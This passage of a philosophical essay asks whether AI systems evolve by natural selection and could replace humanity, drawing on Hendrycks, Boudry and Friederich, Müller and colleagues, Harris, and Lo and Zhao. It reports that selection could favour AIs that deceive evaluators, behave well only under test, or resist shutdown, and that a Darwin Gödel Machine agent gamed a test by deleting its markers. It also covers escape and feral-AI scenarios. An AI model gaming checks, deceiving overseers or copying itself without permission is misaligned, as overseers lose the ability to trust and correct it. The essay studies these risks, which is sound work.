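| Running agent | Memory, tools and instructions | Weights, instructions and sometimes memory | Starting another agent | Software that people set up, or the agent itself | Poorly, while most agents leave no descendants |
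| Training code | Network design and learning rules | Most lines of the program | Copying a program and changing it | Programmers and AI systems | Fairly well, with much borrowing and design |
| Company | Methods, goals and staff | Skills and habits | Founding a new company | Founders and former employees | Poorly, since success mostly means growth |

Some AI systems can be units of selection, and fine-tuned open models probably already are. That alone doesn't make them humanity's successors. Selection favours some members of a population over others, and when one model displaces another, both belong to a population of models. Similarly, we can't infer what will happen to grey squirrels just from one strain of the virus they carry spreading at the expense of another.

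### Sutton's contrast between replication and design

If natural selection requires reproduction, it would not apply to AIs in the age of design that Richard Sutton described to Patel. Sutton still suggests that we could think of them as our offspring.

Part of the difficulty is that Sutton defines replication as copying without understanding, whereas Dawkins's definition of a replicator doesn't depend on whether anyone understands it. A plant breeder who edits a gene in wheat may know exactly what the change does, and the wheat will still reproduce in the field. Engineers likewise design AI models and then copy them.

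Sutton's definition of replication as copying without understanding would also make today's AI models replicated rather than designed, contrary to what he intends. By that definition, the age of design has hardly started. Engineers understand the program that trains a neural network much better than they understand the resulting network. Boudry and Friederich compare these engineers to the farmers who bred crops and animals long before anyone knew about DNA.

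Whether Sutton's future AIs would evolve by natural selection depends on how they design one another. If each AI makes a new one by altering a copy of its own weights or code, the new AI will resemble its designer, and AIs that produce more successors will pass on their features, so Lewontin's conditions hold. But an AI might instead design each new one from first principles to suit a particular job. The new AI then need not resemble its designer, and without that resemblance there is no heredity.

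Sutton seems to have the second case in mind when he predicts that everything will come about "by design and construction rather than by replication". But a few minutes earlier he imagined AIs that send out copies of themselves to learn things, which is reproduction in the ordinary sense, and both cases could occur in the same future.

His main argument for succession does not depend on whether his AIs reproduce. It relies on the claim that the most intelligent beings gain resources and power over time, and a single AI that never reproduced could do that. But if his AIs don't reproduce, he loses the support that the theory of natural selection might have given him.

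### Selection without reproduction

A defender of the evolutionary description can reply that selection doesn't need reproduction, and that it may be enough for some things to last longer or turn up more often than others. A few philosophers of biology have argued for this since the 2000s. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with a computer simulation in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*. They replaced heredity with what they call memory, by which they mean that the mix of types in a population stays fairly stable over time, for whatever reason.

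Their simulations rely on niche construction, in which living things change their surroundings to their own advantage, as beavers do when they build dams. The program contains two types of unit, A and B, and neither can copy itself. The surroundings produce both at random, and an extinction removes every unit at regular intervals. But each A makes a lasting change that leaves the surroundings more likely to produce As. Only these changes survive an extinction, so no A is the parent of any later A.

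In the first simulations, the surroundings initially produced Bs at twice the rate of As. With unlimited resources, As still made up 83% of the population after two extinctions. When Bs could also improve their surroundings, but only half as well, Bs led at first, but As later overtook them.

Papale and colleagues then let type B last twice as long as type A, 20 time steps against 10. When neither type changed its surroundings, type B dominated. When only type A did, it quickly took over. When both did and type A was twice as good at it, the two ended up about equally common. Type A won if the researchers doubled its ability again.

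The last simulation used a grid of 100 small environments, only one of which produced As at the start. At each extinction, every unit had a 1% chance of moving to a neighbouring environment instead of disappearing. Only As changed their surroundings, and Bs again lasted twice as long. After 20 extinctions As dominated the grid, and after 35 they had almost completely replaced Bs.

These results show that the idea is consistent, as Papale and colleagues intended. The results can't show how common such selection is in nature, because the researchers wrote the rule that As lead to more As. The program also never introduces new types, so it can explain how an existing type becomes common, but not how something as complicated as an eye could develop step by step.

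If offices reorganised their work around one kind of AI assistant, companies would have a reason to build more assistants of that kind. They might train each one from random weights, so that no assistant was the parent of another. On Papale and colleagues' account, this could still be natural selection, and so could the spread of AIs that other AIs design from scratch.

If lasting longer is enough for natural selection, too many other things qualify. Waves wear down sandstone pebbles faster than granite ones, so the share of granite on a beach rises because of how the pebbles interact with the sea. By this standard, the pebbles are evolving by natural selection. Lewontin would have excluded them, since he wrote that molecules which play no part in making more of their own kind offer "no possibility of natural selection". Godfrey-Smith considered a population in which a disease kills one type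 more often than another and nobody has offspring. He concluded that such culling is part of natural selection but largely agreed that it isn't enough alone.

Dennett, in work with colleagues, gives persistence a larger role. He suggests that before anything could replicate, some chemical systems lasted or grew better than others, and that this prepared the way for full natural selection. He complains that Godfrey-Smith calls persistence a "weaker link" than reproduction without giving a reason. A fairly good reason is that a pebble that lasts is still one pebble, whereas a successful bacterium can have millions of descendants, any of which might carry the next improvement.

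Papale and colleagues' general definition requires only memory and variation that affects fitness, which they define as the ability to increase the share of similar things in the population. A beach below a cliff that keeps supplying both kinds of stone seems to qualify, although Papale and colleagues mainly emphasize niche construction, and pebbles do little to make their surroundings produce more pebbles. They also name corporations and social institutions as possible candidates, so companies, which fit poorly when reproduction was required, would fit much better here.

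A successionist who accepts all this can say that AI evolves by natural selection, but can say the same of banks and perhaps of beaches, so the description doesn't distinguish AI as humanity's successor. The successionist also has to give up the claim of descent, because things that never reproduce form no lineages, and AIs that evolved this way would not be anyone's offspring in the biological sense.

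## Breeding and uncontrolled selection of AI systems

If a population meets Lewontin's conditions, we can expect it to evolve, but we don't yet know which traits will spread. Cuckoos, which trick other birds into raising their chicks, and sheepdogs, which follow a shepherd's commands, both meet the conditions. Since 2023, researchers have argued over whether AI systems will come to resemble cuckoos or sheepdogs. Much of the argument concerns who decides which systems to copy.

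### Hendrycks's argument

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, as Boudry and Friederich recall. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gave the first full argument for a similar conclusion based on Lewontin's conditions. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
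2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. So the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks supports the first premise by pointing to competition. Companies and armies want agents that beat their rivals' agents, so they adopt the most effective ones, and developers copy whatever succeeds. Customers with different needs create variation. For heredity, he requires only that each version resemble earlier ones, so a model trained from random weights counts if its developers reused an older design or older data.

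Hendrycks concludes that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection, though one might call it artificial selection because people make all these choices. He explains in an appendix that he doesn't separate the two because people under competitive pressure choose what keeps them competitive, whatever they would prefer. For example, a manager who would like a slow, transparent model may have to buy a fast, opaque one because every competitor already has it.

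In the second premise, "selfish" describes behaviour that, whatever its motive, helps an agent spread its own information, often in ways that harm others. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. A male that cared for every cub would leave fewer offspring, so genes for such gentleness would not last.

Hendrycks imagines the same thing happening among companies. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, while a careless one only tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things, so it will tend to do better and other companies will copy it. Agents that are hard to switch off, perhaps because an office has come to depend on them, will also outlast those that are easy to switch off. A few responsible developers can't prevent this if their products lose to everyone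 else's.

Natural selection sometimes produces altruism, but Hendrycks doubts that it would do so between AIs and humans. Animals help others that can return the favour, but humans would have little to offer a far more capable AI. Animals also make sacrifices for relatives, but AIs would be much more closely related to one another than to us. He notes that we are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. A very intelligent AI might instead reason its way to morality. For that to protect us, reasoning would have to lead to moral truths, those truths would have to be good for humans, and the AI would have to act on them. He thinks it would be foolish to risk humanity's future on all three conditions holding.

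He doesn't expect testing to remove selfish agents either. Volkswagen installed software that cut its cars' emissions only during official tests. An agent that could recognise a test might likewise behave well only while it was being tested.

His historical evidence is weaker. Developers moved from transparent programs, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that perform better but are much harder to understand. This suggests that competition can make AI systems less transparent, but a program can be hard to understand without being selfish.

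### The comparison with domestication

In *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" between his premises. The first premise, they say, is plausible if the term covers everything that meets Lewontin's conditions, including a farmer choosing which bull to breed, but the second is plausible only for what they call blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses.

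Dogs are their main counterexample. Dogs vary, inherit their temperaments and leave different numbers of offspring, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. But people often kill dogs that attack humans or keep them from breeding, and many breeds are meek and obedient. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, house cats are at best partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

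Boudry and Friederich think AI is still domesticated, because people control its breeding by deciding which models to develop and release. Uncontrolled selection would begin if varied AI systems copied themselves without human permission and competed with one another. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", the term for domesticated animals that return to breeding on their own.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that natural selection doesn't depend on biology, also shows what his argument still needs. If copies exactly resemble their originals, the equation is

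$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

Here *z* is a trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, and a bar means an average. The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance on the right is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies.

Suppose that half of a group of AI agents are deceptive. If the deceptive agents fool customers, developers might make three copies of each deceptive agent and one of each honest agent. Three quarters of the next generation would then be deceptive. If testers catch most of the deceptive agents, developers might instead make one copy of each deceptive agent and three of each honest agent, and only a quarter would be deceptive. Both cases involve selection, and the outcome depends on what the people doing the selecting want and can detect.

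Hendrycks could reply that an obedient dog is selfish in his sense, because its obedience spreads its genes. Boudry and Friederich consider a similar idea, that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by giving it floppy ears. This adds nothing to the explanation that people like floppy ears. It also makes "selfish" too weak a word for Hendrycks's purpose, because it would apply to spaniels, which don't threaten human control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, uses the word almost as broadly, counting an AI's behavior as selfish if it helps people develop AIs that are more intelligent but harder to interpret. Such behavior could be dangerous, but calling it selfish doesn't make it more likely.

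Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated animals and AI systems aren't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

Hendrycks's better reply is that breeders in a competitive market can't choose freely. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and regulators set minimum standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline.

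But a plane crash is hard to hide, so passengers and regulators can punish an unsafe airline. They can't punish an AI developer for misconduct that nobody has noticed, which is the kind Hendrycks expects selection to favour. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and engineers understand so little of what happens inside it.

Boudry and Friederich also accept part of Hendrycks's conclusion. They think AI systems that reproduced without supervision and competed for resources over many generations would evolve drives like those of animals and resist anyone who tried to switch them off. They quote a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which the military walls off a robot factory and millions of robots fight for control of it, with the winners getting to build more robots like themselves.

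Domesticated animals and plants sometimes escape human control. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral species, notes that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in nature, yet some have established themselves there. An AI bred to be helpful might also do poorly on its own at first, but its descendants wouldn't necessarily all fail.

### Breeding for milk and breeding for intelligence

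In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, these are AI systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". The three think such systems may emerge soon and could bring about a new major transition in evolution.

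Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone setting the criteria. This is nearly the distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but Müller and his colleagues find the breeder scenario much less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich do.

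Their main reason is that AI developers select for cognitive ability. Farmers could breed cows for milk without losing control of them, because a cow that gives more milk is no harder to keep behind a fence. But humans control cows largely because we have more cognitive ability than they do. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that more intelligent systems will be better able to deceive people and escape their control.

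Breeders also selected farm animals for tameness, which made them easier to control, and AI developers similarly train models to follow instructions, so the contrast between the two is too simple. Boudry adds in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess computers now play far better than any human and are no harder to control than before. But a chess computer can only choose moves, while an AI agent with a web browser, a budget and permission to write code has many more ways to get around the people in charge of it. The comparison with breeding is also limited because breeders have no experience with an animal more intelligent than they are.

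Evolvable AI might be dangerous without being very intelligent. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates its mammalian hosts without any intelligence. An AI that copied itself efficiently could also harm people by using resources they need. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* compares this with the bacteria that first released large amounts of oxygen into the atmosphere, making much of the planet hostile to older forms of life.

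In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also worry about selection that continues after a company releases a model. Even if the company selected for docility, a social media platform may select for whatever holds users' attention, and criminals may select for the ability to attack computers. They write that when anyone can copy and alter a model, the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

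### Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Programs have evolved without a breeder choosing among them. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, small programs copied themselves and competed for computer memory and processing time. Random changes made the programs vary. Those that were best at getting themselves copied became more common, without Ray scoring them.

Ray reports that the system produced tens of thousands of different self-copying programs from a single ancestor. Some were parasites, which used other programs' copying instructions instead of carrying their own. Programs immune to the parasites evolved, followed by parasites that could get past the immunity. Hyper-parasites, which exploited the parasites, also evolved. Ray (1995) lists sociality and cheating among the other behaviours that nobody had planned.

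Tierra's programs could not escape because they ran only on a simulated computer with its own machine language. In *The Virtual Computer*, Ray warned that programs evolving in the code of real computers might turn into viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate. Ray could have ended the experiment at any time, but selection within it was uncontrolled because he didn't choose which programs survived.

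Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some current AI research is moving closer to an ecosystem scenario, and their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) uses tests instead of proofs. It keeps an archive of agents that write software. In each round, it picks some of these agents as parents, and each parent produces a modified version of its own code. The system tests the new agents on programming problems, discards those that no longer work, and adds the others to the archive.

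These agents vary, inherit most of their code and differ in how many descendants they leave. They also help to design their own descendants, which no Tierra program did. But people chose the programming problems, and an agent's score on them largely determines whether it becomes a parent. The agents can't change how the system picks parents or maintains the archive. Boudry therefore classifies the Darwin Gödel Machine as domesticated evolution. He quotes a comparison by Anthropic's model Claude, which likened the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics.

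He is right about the original system, but researchers have since developed it further. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates agents by how productive their descendants are, a measure closer to biological fitness. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a system called Hyperagents, in which even the procedure for making modifications can be changed. An agent that can edit this procedure still isn't free to copy itself wherever it chooses, but its designers have fixed less of the process in advance.

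### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered it in July in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry then answered them in *What Does AI Want?*

Boudry's point about multiple breeders largely stands. When thousands of people each choose which models to copy, people are still doing the selecting. Medieval farmers and dog owners had no central plan either, and their different preferences produced many kinds of crops and dogs. Boudry thinks such variety makes it less likely that a single selfish type of AI will win everywhere. That requires preferences to differ, but most buyers of AI want more ability for less money. Breeding can also produce traits that nobody wanted. Many pugs, for example, struggle to breathe because breeders liked flat faces. So what happens to a model after release is a good reason for concern even if uncontrolled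 selection hasn't begun.

Müller and colleagues have the better argument about testing. They expect developers to judge increasingly complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures easy to miss. Suppose a model randomly fails disastrously once in a million tasks. A test of ten thousand tasks would have about a 99% chance of finding no failure, yet the model would fail about a hundred times in a hundred million tasks. Boudry acknowledges some risk, but returns to the comparison with farmers who bred crops without knowing about DNA. Some of their potatoes turned out to be poisonous, as he and Friederich had noted. But a company can run the same faulty model for millions of customers at once, whereas a bad potato variety affects the people who eat it.

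Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training, and that this leverage could help the systems gain the ability to reproduce. Boudry replies that language models only appear to deceive. A moth whose wings fool predators may leave more offspring, but he says a model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. Müller and colleagues don't give an example of deception that built up over generations of models because it helped them spread, so Boudry is right that their account of deception isn't yet Darwinian.

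Boudry's claim that a model has nothing at stake is harder to defend. In his earlier essay, he argued that companies retrain models that behave deceptively and select against such behaviour in later releases. If so, a model's future depends on whether its developers catch it deceiving them. They may then remove the clumsy deceptions and leave the ones they can't detect.

Boudry and Friederich had also objected that the argument from deception risks being circular, because an AI would already have to be selfish to want to hide its selfishness. This is a good objection to stories about deliberate scheming, but selection can favour deceptive traits without any intent to deceive, as it does with the moth's markings.

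Both sides accept the lesson of antibiotic resistance. A drug that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, an incomplete attempt to eliminate self-copying AI would spare the variants best at evading it. For this reason, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction. The analogy is a good guide to what could happen once AI systems copy themselves with inherited differences, but not to how likely that is.

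In experiments, AI systems have already copied themselves without permission. Müller and colleagues take this as a sign that an ecosystem scenario is possible, though they agree that the ability did not evolve. Uncontrolled selection would also require the copies to differ from one another, pass on their differences and keep finding computers to run on.

Even if that happened, Boudry doubts it would be the end of the world. He considers computer viruses the closest existing parallel, and decades of competition between attackers and defenders haven't led to a truly catastrophic outcome. He expects well-behaved AIs to help hunt down feral ones. But human programmers design most of the improvements in computer viruses, so that competition has mainly been between people, and it is weaker evidence about programs that could improve without human authors.

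Boudry also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. A parasite that needs its host is likely to die out with it, but an AI that could maintain its own computers wouldn't need humans. Such an AI would be more like a competitor, and invasive competitors sometimes wipe out native species. Boudry acknowledges that early humans drove several large animals to extinction, but replies that feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated AIs as well as humans. That competition would help protect humans if the domesticated AIs were strong enough and stayed under control.

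The April paper asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", an allusion to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was that stricter regulation could have limited known routes by which new diseases reach humans. On that reading, the comparison supports acting early but doesn't show how close AI is to uncontrolled selection.

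They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry responds that precautions can also do harm, as when several countries suspended a Covid vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. But he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

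Such a ban would require a way to recognise when a system has become dangerous. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable limits. The dispute over the Darwin Gödel Machine shows why such limits are needed, since both sides know how the system works but disagree about how close it is to an ecosystem scenario.

### Successors of models and successors of people

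When humans control the breeding of AI systems, one model can succeed another without succeeding humanity, just as dogs haven't succeeded dog breeders. Boudry and Friederich call GPT-5 the successor of GPT-4, for example, but people decide which models to make. Humans could still lose power through the gradual delegation that Estep describes. If they also let AI systems decide which AIs to copy, humans would no longer control the breeding.

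Uncontrolled selection could make AI our successor in the sense that it replaces us. Hendrycks compares such AIs to an invasive species, and Szathmáry warns in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement that evolvable AI may "replace or at least dominate humans". Hendrycks rejects the idea that AIs are our rightful heirs, and thinks many people who hold it confuse evolution with progress. He adds that unrestrained evolution could also harm AIs by trapping them in constant conflict with one another.

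*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, an essay by a biologist, recalls a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy tried to persuade the biologist that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The essay argues that this can't happen unless computers learn to replicate entirely without human help and continually get better at it. This requirement is sensible for succession through uncontrolled selection, but too strict for replacement in general, which doesn't depend on reproduction.

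## Selection when AI systems design their own descendants

A farmer decides which cow to breed from, but neither the farmer nor the cow designs the calf. An AI model that writes training code for a new model can deliberately change the new model, which may end up having little in common with its designer. Natural selection can still act on designed offspring, but the mathematics that biologists developed for DNA needs some changes to describe this, and one of its most reassuring results no longer holds.

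### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The Price equation for exact copies contains only selection. Designed offspring usually differ from their parents, so they need the full equation, named after the geneticist George Price:

$$\Delta \bar z = \underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}}_{\text{transmission}}$$

The selection term is the same as for exact copies, with *z* for a trait and *w* for the number of offspring. The transmission term is the change that comes from offspring differing from their parents, with more weight on parents that have more offspring. In this term, Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a parent and the average of its offspring, and E is an average over all parents.

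The trait can be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so if offspring always have the same fitness as their parents, the equation becomes

$$\Delta \bar w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w} \ge 0$$

This is a simple version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. A variance can't be negative, so average fitness can't fall. It rises until only the fittest of the original types remain.

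Suppose two variants of an AI system are equally common, and one leaves one copy while the other leaves two. Their average fitness is 1.5. The fitter variant makes up two thirds of the next generation, so the average rises to 1.67. This increase of 0.17 is the initial variance in fitness, 0.25, divided by the initial average of 1.5.

Fisher's theorem does not cover the next two cases, in which the fitter variant designs successors instead of copying itself. If the successors' fitness averages only 1.5, selection still adds 0.17 to the population's average fitness, but transmission subtracts 0.33, so the average falls to 1.33. If the successors average 3, the population average rises to 2.33, and most of the improvement comes from design.

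In living things, transmission usually lowers fitness, because most mutations that affect fitness reduce it. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris explains in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) how the fittest type can be outcompeted as a result. Individuals on a tall, narrow peak of a fitness landscape have many offspring, but mutation soon moves these down the sides. By Harris's formula, if two traits affect fitness and a typical mutation is as large as the peak is wide, a population on a peak of height 4 multiplies by only about 1.5 per generation. A population on a peak half as high but ten times as wide multiplies by about 1.8, so it outgrows the first. Virologists have found this effect in experiments.

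### Harris's tree of programs

Harris replaces random mutation with a branching tree in which each program designs the next ones with certain probabilities. He assumes that the process never returns to an earlier program, because the number of different programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. People control the breeding by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants get, and this amount is the program's fitness. But they can't set the design probabilities, which follow from what each program does when it runs, so they don't control what the descendants are like.

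Fitness need not rise in this model. In the simplest tree, each program designs exactly one successor, so there are never two types for selection to act on. Each program can be worse than the one before, and fitness can fall to zero. Harris admits this seems odd, since it's hard to see why an intelligent system would design inferior successors. But he adds that a temporary fall might be a necessary step toward later success.

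To work out which programs succeed in the long run, Harris defines the lineage exponent. It is the average factor by which a program's lineage multiplies per generation, over an unlimited number of generations:

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty}\left(\bar f_0 \times \bar f_1 \times \cdots \times \bar f_{s-1}\right)^{1/s}$$

Here $\bar f_0$ is the fitness of program *n*, $\bar f_1$ is the average fitness of its immediate successors, and so on. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A's lineage is larger at first, but B's overtakes it in the third generation. After ten generations, B's lineage has a size of 512 and A's is still 3. The exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B.

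A lineage can improve in every generation and still be outcompeted. In one of Harris's examples, a program with a fitness of 1 has two possible successors, with fitnesses of 1.5 and 0.5, and each later change is half as large as the one before. The weaker successor's descendants can approach a fitness of 1, while the stronger one's can approach 2. However good its designers become, the weaker branch's share of the population therefore shrinks toward zero.

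Harris also found that average fitness approaches the highest level the starting program's descendants can reach if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which then produces only more locked copies with the same fitness. Harris calls the second condition η-locking. The locked copies preserve each improvement, and the fittest of them eventually outgrow everything else.

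Under a weaker condition, where each program has a probability η of designing something at least as fit as itself, average fitness can rise and fall forever. Harris can guarantee only a minimum for its long-run geometric mean. If η is 0.1, that minimum is a tenth of the highest reachable fitness.

AI companies do something a little like locking when they keep old weights on a disk. But a locked copy has to keep receiving computing power and making more copies, and companies usually retire old models. Even if the theorem's conditions hold, it applies only to the fitness that people reward. Harris points out that if a single bad program could cause unlimited harm, average fitness could approach its maximum while the expected outcome remained catastrophic.

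### When deception adds to fitness

Harris also considers programs that gain computing power both by being capable and by deceiving the people who evaluate them. He assumes that the two contributions are added together and that the two traits evolve independently. With an upper limit on fitness and η-locking, both traits then rise to their highest reachable levels. If capability earns up to ten units and deception up to two more, a fully capable, deceptive lineage multiplies by 12 each generation, and an equally capable honest one by 10. If they start out equal in size, the deceptive lineage is more than ten times as large after 13 generations.

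This gives Hendrycks's worry about selfish AI a precise form, but Harris assumes that deception pays, which depends on what evaluators can detect.

Harris suggests allocating computing power on the basis of objective, automated tests, so that programs would gain nothing by deceiving human judges. He acknowledges that programs could still exploit the tests. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that did so. The test was meant to detect agents that claimed to have used a tool when they hadn't. The agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on, without fixing the problem. Anyone who trusted the score would have been misled, even though no human judge was involved.

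Harris's model leaves out a good deal. Its programs don't communicate, form alliances or react to what people do, and the branches of its tree never merge, though the lineages of real AI models sometimes do.

### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed adaptation

In 1991 Farmer and Belin predicted that artificial organisms might take control of their own evolution, which would then be much faster than biological evolution. The economist Andrew Lo and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao set out to calculate how much faster.

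In their model, the environment is in one of two states in each generation, and each individual takes one of two actions. One action succeeds in each state. Individuals that choose it have offspring, and the rest have none. A lineage in which everyone took the same action would die out the first time that action failed. The best behaviour is therefore to take each action as often as it succeeds. If the first action succeeds with probability *p* and a lineage takes it with probability *f*, the lineage loses growth, compared with the best behaviour, of

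$$R = p\ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Lo and Zhao call this loss growth regret. It is zero only when *f* equals *p*.

In their main example, *p* changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, and the rest still follow the old one. The population can then adapt in three ways:

- In Darwinian adaptation, behaviour never changes within a lineage, and the better lineage slowly outgrows the other.
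- In Lamarckian adaptation, named after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In the example, this removes a tenth of the remaining error in each generation.
- In agent-directed adaptation, an agent also generates variants of its own behaviour in each generation, and an evaluator keeps the best one before learning begins. In the example, each variant removes a random share of the error, up to half.

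Lo and Zhao simulated the process 200,000 times and found these average times:

| Kind of adaptation | Generations to remove 90% of the regret | Generations to remove 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Darwinian adaptation is slow here mainly because the better lineage starts out so rare. Lamarckian adaptation doesn't depend on that lineage spreading, but it's faster only if learning is effective enough. When learning removes 1% of the error per generation, Lamarckian adaptation takes 223 generations to remove 99% of the regret, which is longer than selection alone takes.

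The advantage of agent-directed adaptation comes partly from the model's assumptions that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator always identifies the best one. The agent also has less control than "agent-directed" implies, because it chooses only how many variants to make. If making variants uses resources, the agent may do best to make fewer when the problem is hard, because each one then achieves less.

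Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator the wrong target. The agent approaches this target as fast as it approached the right one, and making more variants only gets it there sooner. It keeps improving by the evaluator's measure, but its real growth regret never disappears. The population can still recover, because natural selection depends on actual success, so the lineage with the right behaviour eventually outgrows the other. But this may take a very long time. If the right value is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.55, the better lineage needs about 136 generations on average to double in size relative to the other. Recovery also requires that a lineage with the right behaviour still exists, which is a reason not to let one design replace all the rest.

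In the Darwinian case, the population adapts because one lineage almost entirely replaces the other. In the Lamarckian and agent-directed cases with the right target, the old lineage catches up and survives, and selection weakens as the two become alike. Faster adaptation in this model therefore goes with less replacement, though talk of rapidly evolving successors might suggest the opposite.

### How much AI helps to build its successors

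The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

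METR's estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

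METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

AI is much less useful for deciding what to build. METR updated its tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Today's models mostly speed up human designers' work, unlike Harris's programs,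 which design their successors by themselves.

Faster research isn't evidence of selection. If a company uses each model to help build the next, the result closely resembles Harris's simplest tree, with a single line of programs. Selection occurs when the company compares several candidates and develops only the best, or when customers switch from one company's models to another's. Otherwise, any improvement comes through the transmission term and depends on how good the designers are.

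In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That forecast rests on a measured trend, and the theory of natural selection doesn't support it, because designed successors can be better or worse than their designers.

### Successor models and a successor to humanity

In Harris's model, a "successor" is only the next version of a program, as GPT-5 is to GPT-4. A lineage "takes over" when its share of the population approaches 100%, but this population contains only programs. One lineage could therefore take over in this sense while people still decided how much computing power it received. People could also lose control to a mix of AI lineages without any one of them taking over.

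The populations in Lo and Zhao's model are also separate from the human population. When they apply the model to real AI, a generation is one cycle of improvement and an offspring is a modified AI model or agent. People appear as overseers, and Lo and Zhao hope they will keep the ability to halt the process.

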